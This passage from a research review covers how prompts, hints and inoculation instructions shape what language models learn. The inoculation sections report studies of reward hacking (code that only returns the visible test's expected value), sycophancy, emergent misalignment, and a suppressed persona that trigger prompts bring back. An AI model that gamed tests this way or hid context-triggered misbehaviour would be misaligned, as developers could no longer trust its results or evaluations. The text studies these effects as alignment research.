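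A method that diagnoses failures can evidently recover from a bad instruction, at least when feedback is this good. A labelled dataset provides the correct answer whatever the model outputs, as is also the case for Leike and Hutter's pure predictor. A working agent sees only the results of the actions it tries, so a false warning against an action could survive many revisions without ever causing a failure to diagnose.

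*MAGE* (2026) reports the opposite outcome. The starting prompt scored 62.4%, and GEPA's revision of it scored 34.0%. The paper attributes the drop to a small training set, which led GEPA to write rules that fitted a few failures but did harm on other problems. Another method, OPRO, used only the scores of earlier prompts, with no description of what had gone wrong. It returned the starting prompt unchanged every time, so the starting text determined its score.

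Neither experiment shows whether the starting text has a lasting effect on a method that does revise it. The ESPO experiment used only weak prompts, so GEPA might have scored about the same from a strong prompt, or well above its 70.9%. Finding out would require starting the same method from good, bad and empty prompts on the same data and comparing the results as the budget grows. Belikova and colleagues could have run a similar comparison, since they had a handcrafted and a model-written version of every skill. However, they revised only the handcrafted versions, in a single round that raised the share of fully solved tasks by 3.7 to 6.7 points on three models.

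### Learning curves with correct, absent and wrong text

The tests of curated skills and guidance files measure only how much the guidance helps agents before they learn from experience, because the agents carried no notes from one task to the next. The studies of revised guidance include learning, but they mostly compare methods of revision.

*SkillBuffBench* (2026) describes a benchmark that would come closer. It combines three levels of access to skills (none, a curated skill, or automatic choice from an installed library) with memory of earlier work, switched on or off. The paper gives only the design so far, and none of the conditions includes deliberately wrong text.

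A fuller experiment could give agents 60 tasks from one project in random order. One group would start with a correct guidance file, one with a file containing a few false claims, one with irrelevant text of the same length, and one with no file. Half of each group would keep notes between tasks. Success and running cost on the first tasks would measure the head start, their change over the sequence would measure learning speed, and their values on the last tasks would show the final level. The experimenter could then delete the file and give the agents more tasks to see how much of its influence had passed into the notes.

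The choice of false claims affects how much keeping notes helps. Suppose the full set of tests takes 20 minutes but is listed in the file as taking one, and the agent runs it once per task. An agent that notes the true time after the first task wastes 20 minutes, while one without notes can waste 20 hours over 60 tasks. If the file instead contains a warning that the tests take 20 minutes when they really take one, an obedient agent never runs them, so it never learns the true time and keeping notes won't help.

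With 20 sequences in each of the eight groups, the experiment would need 9,600 attempts, about as many as the main comparison in *SkillsBench*. Sonnet 4.5 cost roughly $1.20 per task in the tests by Gloaguen and colleagues, and at that rate the experiment would cost about $12,000. Each group would make 200 attempts over its first ten tasks, enough by a rough calculation to detect a difference of about 15 percentage points in success rate. Detecting smaller differences would require more sequences, or a measure that varies less by chance than passing or failing, such as time or cost.

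## Training experiments in which hints speed up learning

A guidance file helps an agent only while the agent can read it. Text used in training can have a more lasting effect, because a model that solves a problem with a hint can learn from its own solution and later manage without the hint. Most of the evidence comes from mathematics, where a program can check the final answer.

### When every attempt fails

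In a common training method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the model makes several rollouts for each problem. A checker gives each rollout a reward of 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. GRPO then scores each rollout against the others for the same problem:

advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group

Training makes rollouts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative one less likely. If one of eight rollouts succeeds, its advantage is about 2.6, and each failure gets about −0.4. If all eight fail, every reward equals the average, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

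A model that solves a problem 1% of the time has about an 8% chance (1 − 0.99⁸) of at least one success in eight rollouts, so it learns something on about one in 13 visits to the problem. If a hint raises the success rate to 30%, that chance rises to about 94%. If the success rate without a hint is only 0.01%, the model learns something on about one in 1,250 visits. It hardly ever gets the evidence that would change its policy, like the learner that believed a false warning.

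### Hints only after failure

In *Adaptive Guidance Accelerates Reinforcement Learning of Reasoning Models*, Nath, Lau and colleagues (2025) first used ordinary training on five Qwen 2.5 models with between 0.5 and 72 billion weights. Most of the problems a model learned to solve were ones it could already solve at least once in 16 attempts. Training mainly made occasional successes reliable, so a model could learn little from problems it never solved.

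Their algorithm, Guide, tries to supply the missing successes:

1. The model makes a group of rollouts from the plain prompt, which contains only the problem.
2. If any of them succeeds, training continues as in GRPO. If all fail, the program adds a hint to the prompt and the model makes a second group of the same size.
3. The program calculates advantages over both groups together, so a hinted success stands out against the failures.
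4. It updates the model to make the successful text more likely after the plain prompt.

The last step needs a correction because the model wrote the successful text with the hint in view. For each token (a word or part of a word), Guide takes the probability the current model gives it after the plain prompt and divides that by the probability it had when the model wrote it. If a token had a probability of 20% with the hint and has 2% without it, the ratio is 0.1, and the token initially counts a tenth as much. Nath and colleagues then rescale these ratios to strengthen the signal from tokens that the model would rarely write without the hint. They also removed GRPO's usual limit on the ratios, which had made training break down after about 50 steps.

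The Guide paper proves a theorem about a single, very small update. If hinted rollouts on unsolved problems have a positive advantage on average, the update raises expected success without hints more than a GRPO update would. This condition is easy to meet because Guide gives hints only when every plain rollout has scored zero, so a single hinted success puts the hinted group's average score above the combined average.

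The extra gain is proportional to

p × (1 − p)ᵏ × average hinted advantage

where p is the success rate without the hint and k is the number of plain rollouts. With eight rollouts and a fixed hinted advantage, the gain is largest when p is about 11%. At 1% it is about a fifth as large, so very hard problems improve slowly at first. The proof also ignores how an update for one problem affects the others, and it leaves out the rescaling of the ratios. It explains why hints should help but doesn't guarantee that a whole training run will end better.

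### What Guide gained

Nath and colleagues trained models on about 94,000 mathematics problems with known solutions. GPT-4o read each solution and wrote three to five hints that progressed from general principles to the method without revealing key steps. The table shows the percentage of problems solved without hints, averaged over seven benchmarks that range from school word problems to the American AIME competition.

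| Model and limit on text length | GRPO, one attempt | Guide, one attempt | GRPO, 16 attempts | Guide, 16 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion weights, 4,000 tokens | 49.3 | 51.0 | 67.1 | 70.2 |
| 7 billion weights, 8,000 tokens | 49.3 | 49.6 | 68.4 | 72.2 |
| 32 billion weights, 8,000 tokens | 52.9 | 56.3 | 71.8 | 74.1 |

The gains are uneven. With the longer limit, the smaller model gains almost nothing on one attempt, and on the 2024 AIME it scored 10 points lower with Guide than with GRPO. The larger model gains 3.4 points on one attempt, but more than half of that comes from the 2024 AIME, which has only 30 problems. If every problem counts equally instead of every benchmark, the larger model's gain is 1.9 points.

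Early in training, the model trained with Guide had a lower success rate on plain prompts than the one trained with GRPO, but it overtook it later. Guide also makes up to twice as many rollouts on a problem the model can't solve, so some of its advantage may come from the extra attempts rather than the content of the hints. A comparison with irrelevant text of the same length would have helped to separate the two.

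Nath and colleagues' most striking result is that selective hints worked much better than constant ones. In the first set-up in the table, giving hints only when every rollout had failed led to a score of 51.0 on one attempt, and giving them whenever fewer than a quarter of the rollouts succeeded led to 50.5. Giving them every time led to 41.0, barely above the untrained model's 38.4. Text in the prompt can therefore reduce what a model learns as well as speed up its learning. The experiment is much better evidence for selective hints than the paper's attempted proof that they do at least as well as constant ones. That conclusion doesn't follow from the paper's formulas, which favour constant hints whenever hinted rollouts still have a positive advantage after a success without hints.

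### Adjusting the amount of help

Guide gives every failed problem its full set of hints. *Rationale-Guided Policy Optimization* (RGPO; Phan, Hegde and colleagues, 2026) instead adjusts how much of a known solution the model sees. It cuts the solution into equal pieces and shows none of them on the first pass through the problems. If all the plain rollouts for a problem fail, the next pass reveals one more piece, and if any succeeds, it reveals one fewer. With four plain rollouts, the amount of help tends to shrink once the model solves a problem without help about 16% of the time.

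The model then tries the problem again with the partial solution, its earlier answer and the checker's scores in the prompt. RGPO keeps a hinted answer only if it scores higher than every plain rollout for that problem. It then trains the model to produce the kept answers from the plain prompt, using ordinary supervised learning, which raises the probability of a given text. RGPO does not apply Guide's correction, so an answer the model would almost never have written without the hint still has a substantial effect on training.

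Phan and colleagues analyse a simplified problem with one right and one wrong response, in which the learner's initial success rate is p. Without hints, the expected learning time grows at least in proportion to 1/p. If strong enough hints lead to success at some minimum rate, it grows no faster than the logarithm of 1/p. Lowering p from 1% to 0.01% therefore raises the lower bound without hints about a hundredfold, but only about doubles the upper bound with hints.

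For a language model with 3 billion weights, the average score on four mathematics benchmarks was 16.1 before training, 19.7 after GRPO and 26.8 after RGPO. HINT, an earlier method that also helps with failed attempts, reached 21.8 after ten passes through the problems, compared with three for RGPO. The most direct measurement of learning speed comes from a small model that also reads images. With RGPO, it reached GRPO's level in about a third as many training steps and finished with a higher score.

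These gains may not all come from the hint, because on its second attempt the model also sees its first answer and how it scored. On puzzles where the goal is to make 24 from four numbers, RGPO solved 40.0% with partial solutions and 36.7% with feedback on errors alone. All the scores in that comparison are multiples of one-thirtieth, so the difference is probably one puzzle out of 30.

The evidence for adjusting the amount of help comes mostly from comparisons with showing the full solution every time. Models that always saw the solution got high rewards during training but did worse once it was removed. In a simulation, one version learned to answer 71% of the hard training problems but only 1% of new ones, no better than guessing. These results are good evidence against always showing the full solution, but they don't establish that adjusting help piece by piece works better than giving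 a fixed partial hint after each failure.

### When the hints are wrong

In the main experiments, the hints came from known solutions, so they were usually correct. Phan and colleagues tested deliberately wrong hints only in the simulation, where a problem is a series of decisions with 16 options each. Hard problems include four decisions, drawn from eight hard types, on which the learner starts with no preference. For three of these types, the reference solution always gives a wrong option. When the learner can see the solution, it follows each step 70% of the time and otherwise chooses for itself.

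| Training method | Success on new hard problems, without hints |
|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.0% |
| GRPO plus imitation of the reference solution | 12.8% |
| RGPO without the check on hinted answers | 12.8% |
| RGPO | 99.5% |

The learner also picked up the three errors through imitation. With the check, RGPO kept an average of only 7.4 hinted answers per run. These were enough because the same decisions recur across problems, so each answer helped with many other problems.

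A partly wrong solution can still be useful, as a short calculation shows. Ignoring the easy decisions, a learner that guesses all four hard ones succeeds once in 65,536 attempts. If it can see a fully correct solution, it succeeds about 27% of the time. If one of the four recommendations is wrong, the learner has to depart from the solution at that step and guess correctly, which lowers its success rate to 0.7%, still more than 400 times the rate without help. If three of the four are wrong, it does worse than it would by guessing.

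A hint in RGPO works like the steering described at the start of the report, which limits the damage from bad advice. Suppose the learner makes four plain rollouts and four with a hint so bad that they all fail. If plain rollouts succeed 1% of the time, the chance of at least one success is about 4%, compared with about 8% if all eight were plain. This slows learning, but the false advice does not enter the weights.

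This protection depends on the checker, and the simulation's checker was unusually good because it rewarded a reasoned answer only if every decision was right. A mathematics checker normally tests only the final answer. Phan and colleagues give an example in which the model had to find the smallest square number above 1 whose number of factors is also a square. Its first answer, 36, was correct but in the wrong format, and scored zero. The revised answer fixed the format and got full marks, so RGPO would train the model on all of it, including some irrelevant remarks about perfect numbers. If a hint led the model to the right answer by a false method, that answer could also pass the checker.

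Phan and colleagues also tested the trained models with misleading text, which they made by shuffling the steps of a correct solution. A model trained with full solutions scored 33.6% without help and 20.4% with the shuffled text. The model trained with RGPO scored 38.4% without help and 25.5% with the shuffled text. Both models lost about 13 points, and the RGPO model did better with the shuffled text because it was already better at the problems. Phan and colleagues conclude instead that RGPO makes a model more resistant to bad hints.

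### Whether hints narrow what a model finds

If a hint always points to the same method, the model might stop finding others. Guide shows no clear sign of this. Nath and colleagues report that Guide's outputs kept a higher entropy, meaning they were more varied, than those of the comparison methods throughout training. Guide also solved more problems than GRPO in all three set-ups when allowed 16 attempts. In one of the image-model experiments, RGPO's entropy stayed close to GRPO's.

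When Nath and colleagues trained the smaller model to imitate written solutions, its success rate with 16 attempts fell from 58.1% to 53.8%, although its rate with one attempt rose slightly. Training with constant hints gave a 16-attempt rate of 60.0%, well below the 67.1% reached with GRPO. These results suggest that fixed solutions and constant hints both limit what a model can solve in repeated attempts.

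However, neither entropy nor success in 16 attempts measures how many different methods a model uses. A model could have high entropy because it words one proof in sixteen ways, or it could solve more problems while using only one technique for each. To test directly whether hints narrow the range of methods, researchers would need to take problems with several known solutions and count how many the model finds when trained with and without hints.

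### From the prompt into the weights

Both Guide and RGPO move the benefit of a prompt into the weights, but only when the result passes the checker. Context distillation does this without a reward. A "teacher" model has the instruction in its prompt, and a "student" model learns to give the same answers without it. In self-distillation, the teacher and student can be the same model with different prompts. For example, if the model chooses option D 90% of the time with an instruction that praises D and 50% of the time without it, training raises the 50% towards 90%.

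A simple version collects the teacher's answers and trains the student on them. In the on-policy version, the student writes the answer and the teacher provides the probability it would have given each token. Phan and colleagues cite two 2026 papers on this approach, *Self-Distilled Reasoner* and *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*. They chose not to use it partly because it needs an extra run of the teacher and a lot of memory for the token probabilities.

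Distillation copies the effect of an instruction whether or not the instruction is true. If the instruction falsely praises D, the student learns to prefer D without having tried it, and deleting the instruction no longer removes that preference. Later rewards may correct the error, but distillation itself does not. Distillation also makes it harder to tell how an instruction works, because a prior, a choice bias and a change of goal can all produce the same answers for the student to copy.

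### Training on written skills

Skills are a natural candidate for this kind of transfer because an agent otherwise has to find and read them for every task. *SkillGym* (Ge, Shao and colleagues, 2026) turned human-written skills into 2,756 tasks with automatic checks. Four models attempted the tasks with skills available, and Ge and colleagues then used supervised learning to train a weaker model, with 35 billion weights, to imitate 8,364 successful attempts. They leave reinforcement learning on the tasks to future work.

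In a smaller test, reported in *Procedural-Skill SFT Across Capacity Tiers*, Strozzi (2026) trained three models on 353 worked answers, always with the relevant skill in the prompt, and tested them on 200 new tasks that used the same 40 skills. The first two rows of the table show Ge and colleagues' results on SkillsBench, the benchmark of curated skills described earlier, and the other three show Strozzi's.

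| Model | Before training, no skill | Before training, with skill | After training, no skill | After training, with skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35 billion weights, in Claude Code | 12.1% | 23.3% | 26.8% | 51.5% |
| 35 billion weights, in Codex | 0.7% | 5.3% | 21.1% | 33.0% |
| 0.8 billion weights | 66.5% | 59.0% | 71.0% | 70.5% |
| 2 billion weights | 75.5% | 81.5% | 81.5% | 91.5% |
| 4 billion weights | 85.0% | 84.0% | 92.0% | 98.5% |

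Part of the gain remained without the skill text. In Claude Code, training improved Ge and colleagues' model by 28 points with skills and by 15 without them. After training, the model did better without skills than it had done with them before training.

It is less clear that the content of the skills moved into the weights. If it had, the trained models should have gained less from reading the skills again. Instead, the benefit of having the skill text grew in every row, rising from 11 points to 25 in Claude Code. This suggests that the models mostly learned how to carry out long tasks and follow written procedures.

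Other details of SkillGym support that reading. Only 37% of the successful attempts used for training explicitly invoked the relevant skill. The trained model also improved on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks that doesn't supply skills, by 19 points in Claude Code and 36 in Codex. Training a model on equally successful attempts made without skills would show how much the skill text contributed, but the reported comparisons vary the teacher models and the harness instead.

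Strozzi's results are closer to a test of the text itself, since every training example included a skill. But he trained each model only once, and Claude Opus wrote the skills, tasks and worked answers and graded the results. A second grader, GPT-5.4, agreed closely with Opus's scores. The skill text lowered the smallest model's score by 7.5 points before training and made almost no difference after it, so that model had apparently learned to cope with the instructions more than to benefit from them.

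## Training experiments in which instructions change what is learned

Hints change how often a model has a success to learn from. Instructions can also change what a model learns from the same examples. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) showed this in *Inoculation Prompting*, using mathematics problems whose worked answers were all in Spanish and in capital letters. They trained copies of Qwen2.5-7B on these answers, varying only the system prompt. They then tested each copy with a neutral system prompt that it had not seen in training.

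| System prompt during training | Test answers in English capitals | Test answers in ordinary Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| "You are a helpful assistant." | 2% | 0% |
| "You always respond in Spanish." | 75% | 0% |
| "You always speak in all-caps." | 0% | 96% |

The first copy learned both habits together. Each of the others mainly learned the habit its prompt had not mentioned, although no training answer was in English capitals or in ordinary Spanish. The result depends somewhat on the test prompt, as the 75% fell to 35% with a slightly different neutral prompt.

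### Asking for the unwanted behaviour

Developers often have training examples that teach a model both useful and unwanted behaviour. In inoculation prompting, they train on these examples with an added instruction to produce the unwanted behaviour, and leave the instruction out when they use the model. The unwanted behaviour then appears less often than if they had trained without the instruction. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, developed the same method independently and adopted the name Tan had given it.

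They tested it in four settings. One involved reward hacking, earning a high score in a way the designer did not intend. The training data consisted of coding problems with one test case each, and every answer just returned the value that the test expected. Such an answer passes the visible test but fails on other inputs.

| Task | Unwanted habit in the examples | With a matching instruction | With an unrelated instruction |
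|---|---|---|---|
| Coding problems | Code that works only for the visible test | Less hacking and more correct solutions | Much worse |
| Scoring restaurant reviews | Higher scores for reviews that mention ambiance | The best instruction recovered most of the lost accuracy | Much worse |
| Finding greatest common divisors | Agreeing with the user, who was always right in training | Most instructions that presented the user as right reduced agreement with wrong answers | Poor |
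| Replying to Reddit posts | Insulting language | Four of five instructions lowered a harassment score | Worse |

The unrelated instructions included "Answer in English" and "Do not write any code in C#". Because they failed, a difference between the training prompt and the test prompt can't alone explain the results. In the coding task, the model wrote more correct solutions after training with two of the four matching instructions than it did before training. Wichers and colleagues think it learned Python syntax and how to follow instructions from the hacked answers without learning to hack.

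The wording of the instruction matters a great deal. Training with "Behave as if the above solution is correct" reduced agreement with wrong answers, but the effect shrank sharply when "Respond" replaced "Behave". Training with instructions to praise the user made the model praise users less, but it still agreed with their mistakes. A 2026 follow-up, *Why Inoculation Prompting Fails on Sycophancy*, tested the method on a version of the task rebuilt to rule out shortcuts. In that version, the method rarely led the model to reject the false answer and supply the right one.

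### Narrow habits that spread

Training a model on one kind of bad behaviour can make it behave badly in general, an effect known as emergent misalignment. For example, a model that learns to write insecure code without telling the user may also start to lie or give dangerous advice on unrelated subjects. Tan and colleagues found that training with the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" greatly reduced this effect for three sets of examples. One set expressed only harmless, eccentric tastes in art and music.

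The models still wrote insecure code without the instruction, so the instruction had blocked the general lesson and left the narrow one. A placebo prompt, which described a coding assistant in similar words but did not mention errors, failed to block the general lesson. *Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining*, from 2026, reports that in three models with 6.9 billion weights, strong instructions reduced emergent misalignment from about 7% of answers to 0.2 or 0.3%, and did better than placebo prompts.

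In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic tested the idea in reinforcement learning set up like the company's commercial training. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes the study. Models that learned to reward hack also began to misbehave more broadly. When the training prompt presented the hacking as acceptable, that broader misbehaviour fell by 75 to 90% in tests without the prompt. Anthropic has started to use the method in training Claude.

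In a variant of the experiment, MacDiarmid and colleagues changed the prompts in finished attempts to permit hacking, then trained a model to imitate those attempts. The misbehaviour still spread, especially to tests in which the model acts as an agent. Dubiński and colleagues suggest that the source of the attempts matters. In reinforcement learning, the model writes each attempt with the permission in view, so the permission already explains what it wrote. The model has more to learn from an attempt that it would not have written under that prompt. Mallen notes in *Alex Mallen's Shortform* that general permission worked in Anthropic's reinforcement learning, while imitation needed instructions specific to the misbehaviour. Writing such instructions requires knowing in advance how the model will cheat.

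### What an example is evidence of

An inoculation prompt changes what a training example is evidence of, and it need not make any claim about payoffs. This differs from a prior about facts, such as a false claim that option D pays off 80% of the time. That claim gives the learner a wrong starting estimate, but each later failure of D still counts as a failure.

Suppose an observer thinks there is a 1% chance that an assistant is malicious. A malicious assistant would write insecure code 90% of the time and an ordinary one 1% of the time. After one insecure answer, the observer should raise the chance of malice to about 48%. If the user had requested insecure code, and an ordinary assistant would comply 80% of the time, the same answer would raise the chance only to 1.1%, and ten such answers would raise it to about 3%. More examples make little difference because the request explains each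 of them too. Learning biases in people also change how much outcomes count, but they distort the evidence, whereas this observer is right to discount it.

Dubiński and colleagues describe an earlier experiment that follows this pattern. Models trained on insecure code became broadly misaligned, but models trained on the same code did not appear to become so if the users in the training examples had requested insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a class.

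### Why expected behaviour teaches less

Training raises the probability of the text in the examples, and it pushes hardest where the model gave that text a low probability. As a simplification, suppose one score determines the probability p that the model shows a behaviour, with p = 1/(1 + e^(−score)). An example of the behaviour then pushes the score up in proportion to 1 − p. To use made-up numbers, the push is 0.95 if p is 0.05, but only 0.10 if an instruction has already raised p to 0.90.

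In the Spanish example, the instruction to speak Spanish makes Spanish likely but leaves capitals unlikely, so most of the remaining push is towards capitals. The push can also be negative. If only half the examples show the behaviour, it averages 0.5 − p, which is −0.40 when p is 0.90. A member of the Wichers project gives a similar explanation in an online discussion, *Inoculation prompting*. On this view, the method works by getting the model to behave worse than the examples do, so training does not strengthen the bad behaviour.

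Wichers and colleagues put the idea in a formula for the behaviour without the instruction:

change from training = k × (level in the examples − level under the instruction before training)

Here k measures how well a change learned with the instruction carries over to prompts without it. Suppose the examples score 80 out of 100 for some trait, the untrained model scores 10, and the instruction raises the untrained model to 70. If k is 1, the trained model scores 20 without the instruction, compared with 80 after ordinary training. In a small test with GPT-4.1 mini, k was usually close to 1. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) derives a similar subtraction for rewards, in which the model has to learn only the part that the instruction does not explain.

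The formula also predicts when inoculation will damage a wanted trait. When the training examples were both playful and brief, an instruction to be brief kept the model from learning brevity but left playfulness almost intact. When they were empathetic and playful, an instruction to be playful also kept the model from learning empathy, because playful answers tend to be empathetic.

### Tests of the explanation

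If the explanation is right, instructions that bring out more of the behaviour before training should protect better. Wichers and colleagues found correlations of 0.57 to 0.90 between the two in four comparisons. Grant, Gillioz and colleagues (2026) measured the surprise directly in *Shifting the Gradient*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on answers written in an "evil" persona and scored the trained model's answers from 0 to 100 for that trait.

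| Prompt during training | Average surprise per token before training | Trait score after training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.70 | About 92 |
| Matching | 3.36 | About 32 |
| Neutral | 3.83 | About 87 |

The neutral prompts did not make the examples less surprising and barely protected the model. Random sentences protected it even less. Matching prompts did little to remove the trait from a model that already had it, which is to be expected if they work mainly by leaving the model less to learn from training.

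Other results don't fit the simple formula well. In the coding task, none of the instructions made the untrained Qwen model hack, so by the formula the push should have stayed near its maximum, yet the instructions worked. Three instructions that often made the model agree with wrong answers gave little protection against learning to do so. Tan and colleagues also trained a model on lists of numbers written by another model that had been told to love owls. Such training can pass on the preference. A prompt about hating owls prevented this, but a prompt about loving birds did not, which suggests that the word "owl" mattered more than the prompt's meaning.

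Grant and colleagues also studied a related defence that uses activation steering to push the model towards the trait during training. At the steering strengths that worked well, this defence made the examples more surprising to the model, so reducing surprise can't be the only way to protect a model. They then removed the part of the training signal that pointed along the internal direction associated with the trait. Inoculation protected the model just as well without it, with a trait score of 1.1 compared with 1.2. This rules out one explanation of how the instruction works inside the network, but there is still no complete explanation.

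A rival explanation is that the model learns to show the behaviour only when the training prompt is present. Riché and Warncke (2026), in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, showed that even a fixed, arbitrary prompt can keep a trait from appearing when that prompt is absent. This can't be the full explanation, because neutral prompts failed in the other studies and Tan's models kept writing insecure code without the instruction. But it is probably part of the explanation, since most of the trait that had survived inoculation disappeared when Grant and colleagues changed the system prompt between training and testing.

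Developers could try to stop a prompt from serving as a cue by rewording it from one example to the next. Riché and Warncke found that this sometimes restored wanted traits but often weakened the suppression of unwanted ones. Grant and colleagues saw the same trade-off. A single fixed prompt reduced the sycophancy score from 94 to about 6, while a random choice among three prompts reduced it only to 41. But when they wrote the "evil" answers in capitals, a single prompt also largely stopped the model from learning the capitals, while with three prompts the model still learned about half of them.

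### Suppressed behaviour can return

A model that has learned to behave badly only in certain contexts can pass a test that leaves those contexts out. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on data that included 90 answers matching the biography of a notorious dictator. Without an inoculation instruction in training, the model gave the dictator's name as its own in 31% of test answers. When it was trained with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character", it almost never did so in most runs if the test had no system prompt. Putting the instruction back during the test raised the rate to nearly 100%, far above the rate without inoculation.

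Other prompts brought the persona back, including "When roleplaying, be funny!" and even "Never adopt any unexpected characters". The rates varied widely between training runs, from 0 to 90% for the roleplaying prompt. A different inoculation prompt suppressed the persona in every run, and only prompts very similar to it brought the persona back.

Training on the examples with a legitimate purpose had a similar weakness. GPT-4.1 models trained this way seemed safe when asked ordinary questions, but they gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time when the question included similar classroom wording. GPT-4o models rarely gave such answers.

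Training a model on its own answers reduces misalignment, though not reliably. Dubiński and colleagues trained models on deliberately wrong answers to trivia questions, then tested them with the training instruction still in place. GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers to other questions 11.6% of the time after training on its own answers, compared with 21.6% after training on another model's. Using the model's own answers also helped DeepSeek-V3.1 but not Qwen3-32B. Including written reasoning in the training examples helped too, with DeepSeek-V3.1's rate at 3.1% with the reasoning and 6.3% with it deleted. Anthropic's reinforcement learning also trains the model on its own answers and includes written reasoning, which may partly explain why inoculation worked well there. Dubiński and colleagues did not test reinforcement learning.

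Inoculation may also make a model easier to misuse. In two of the six models that Wichers and colleagues tested, it increased compliance with requests for the unwanted behaviour. They also saw early signs that protection weakens with longer training. The conference version of Tan's paper, *Inoculation Prompting*, has a more cautious subtitle than the original, with "reduce trait expression" instead of "suppress".

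### Training on the interpretation first

Earlier training can supply part of the explanation, so the instruction doesn't have to contain all of it. Tan and colleagues first trained a model to speak German when the prompt named it Alice and Spanish when the prompt named it Bob. They then trained it on German answers with the prompt "You are Alice." Afterwards it still spoke Spanish as Bob. When they skipped the first stage, the same German training made the model speak German as Bob too. The effect was weaker when they used capitals in place of German.

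Documents that state principles could also change what a model learns from later examples. Suppose a developer has examples in which an assistant declines to recommend shares. One model first trains on documents explaining that the assistant avoids claims it can't verify, and another on documents explaining that financial advice requires a licence. Both then train on the same examples. If the documents have this effect, the examples should make the first model more cautious about unverified medical claims, but not the second.

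The evidence that such early training changes what a model learns later is mixed. *Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining* compared two models whose early training was meant to encourage good behaviour with one model without it. After training on the same harmful examples without inoculation, all three showed emergent misalignment in 6.6 to 7.3% of answers, so the early training had not noticeably changed what the models learned from those examples.

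*Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) describes a more targeted attempt, which uses an intermediate stage of training and an invented "quarantine" word. Later training pairs the risky examples with prompts containing this word. The misbehaviour still returned under prompts that resembled the training prompts. It also often returned when the prompt negated the quarantine or replaced the invented word with an English synonym, although the strength of the effect varied widely between runs.

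## How a writer's errors persist and are passed on

Training can make an instruction's effect on a model last after the text is removed, and the writer's mistakes can last with it. A guidance file may contain a factual error, such as the wrong duration for the tests, omit an option that would have worked, or pass on the writer's preference for one of two equally good tools.

### What would show that an error has become entrenched

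If a learner follows a false claim at the start, that shows only that it read the claim. To show that the error has become entrenched, an experimenter must test the learner after it has met, or could easily have met, enough contrary outcomes to correct the error. The learner must still act on the claim more often than one with the same amount of experience and no text. The evidence is most convincing when the error persists after the text is deleted, or appears in a second learner that never read the text.

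When a writer leaves out an option, the text contains no false sentence to check. The omission is probably affecting readers if they try that option less often than learners who received no text, and the gap persists with experience. If both groups ignore the option, the text isn't the cause.

Preferences are even harder to test, because a lasting preference between equally good options, such as a recommended card deck over another, does not prove poor learning. Experimenters would have to randomly assign readers to writers with opposite preferences and find that, much later, the readers still tended to share their writer's preference. To show harm, they could then reduce the reward for the preferred option and see whether readers kept choosing it.

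### Evidence that nobody collects

A false first impression, like a false warning, can last because the learner avoids the option that would disprove it. Harris and colleagues studied this in 2020 with two bags of coloured balls, both holding three balls of one colour to every one of the other. The computer made the first 16 draws, 12 from one bag and 4 from the other. People tended to link the bag they had seen more often with the more common colour, so by the time they began choosing for themselves, they believed that the bags differed.

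Each draw now won or lost points. When 75% of draws won, people settled on the bag they thought was better and kept their false impression to the end. When only 25% won, they sampled the bags fairly evenly and corrected the impression. This may be because people who are winning seldom have a reason to try the other bag. Suppose someone tries it only after two losses in a row. The chance that two given draws both lose is about 6% when 75% of draws win and about 56% when 25% win.

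A follow-up, *The road not taken* (Vanlooy, Harris and colleagues, 2026), complicates the earlier findings by separating gains from losses. In one experiment with 300 people, each draw won 10 points or nothing. In another with 301 people, each draw lost 10 points or nothing. The table shows how far apart people thought the two bags were, in percentage points, when the true difference was zero.

| Outcomes | Share of draws with the better outcome | Before free choice | After 84 free choices |
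|---|---|---|---|
| Win or nothing | 75% | 10 | 4 |
| Win or nothing | 25% | 13 | 2 |
| Nothing or loss | 75% | 9 | 7 |
| Nothing or loss | 25% | 14 | 1 |

Only the 7 among the final estimates differed reliably from zero. The impression lasted when people rarely lost, but plentiful rewards alone did not preserve it. Vanlooy and colleagues suggest that people credit an avoided loss to their own choice, and so never learn that the other bag would have been just as safe. That may be right, but the difference between the 4 and the 7 could be due to chance, so I hesitate to conclude that gains and losses work differently.

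These first impressions came from a lopsided sample, not from text, and keeping them did no harm because the bags were identical. A one-sentence written warning could create the same situation, possibly with a much larger error.

### Evidence that counts for less

People can also keep an error while contrary evidence reaches them on every trial. In *Social information creates self-fulfilling prophecies in judgments of pain*, Yazdanpanah, Jung and colleagues (2026) had 111 people feel heat on the forearm, watch videos of other people in pain, and mentally rotate objects. Before each trial, participants saw ten dots that supposedly showed how ten earlier participants had rated the same thing. The researchers had actually generated the dots at random around a high or low average, so the dots gave no information about what was coming.

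High dots led people to expect more pain or effort and to report more of it afterwards. The effect shrank only modestly over three days and up to 72 trials. Selective sampling can't explain this, because participants had no options to choose between and received every stimulus.

In the best-fitting model, people report a weighted average of the stimulus (about 0.8) and their expectation (about 0.2). They then move the expectation towards what they felt, and move it further when the outcome agrees with the dots. After high dots, for example, unexpectedly strong pain changes the expectation more than unexpectedly mild pain does.

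Suppose the heat is 30, 50 or 70 on some scale, equally often, and people learn three times as fast from outcomes that agree with the dots. The expectation after high dots then settles at 58, where the upward and downward corrections balance, and the expectation after low dots settles at 42. The learning bias keeps both from reaching the true average of 50. With equal learning rates, both would reach it, though people's distorted experience of the heat would slow the correction.

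The experiment doesn't quite show that an old suggestion persists, though, because participants saw new dots before every trial, much as an agent rereads its guidance file at the start of every session. A model without any learning, in which people lean towards the latest dots, best described some participants in the video and rotation tasks. People may also have shifted their ratings without feeling anything different.

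### A written stereotype

In *Transmission of societal stereotypes to individual-level prejudice through instrumental learning*, Schultner, Stillerman and colleagues (2024) had participants read about two groups whose members could share points with them in a game. One group supposedly came from an affluent society with little crime and had a reputation for honesty and generosity. The other supposedly came from a poor, violent society and had a reputation for hostility and dishonesty. The descriptions followed American stereotypes of White and Black people, but the groups had neutral labels.

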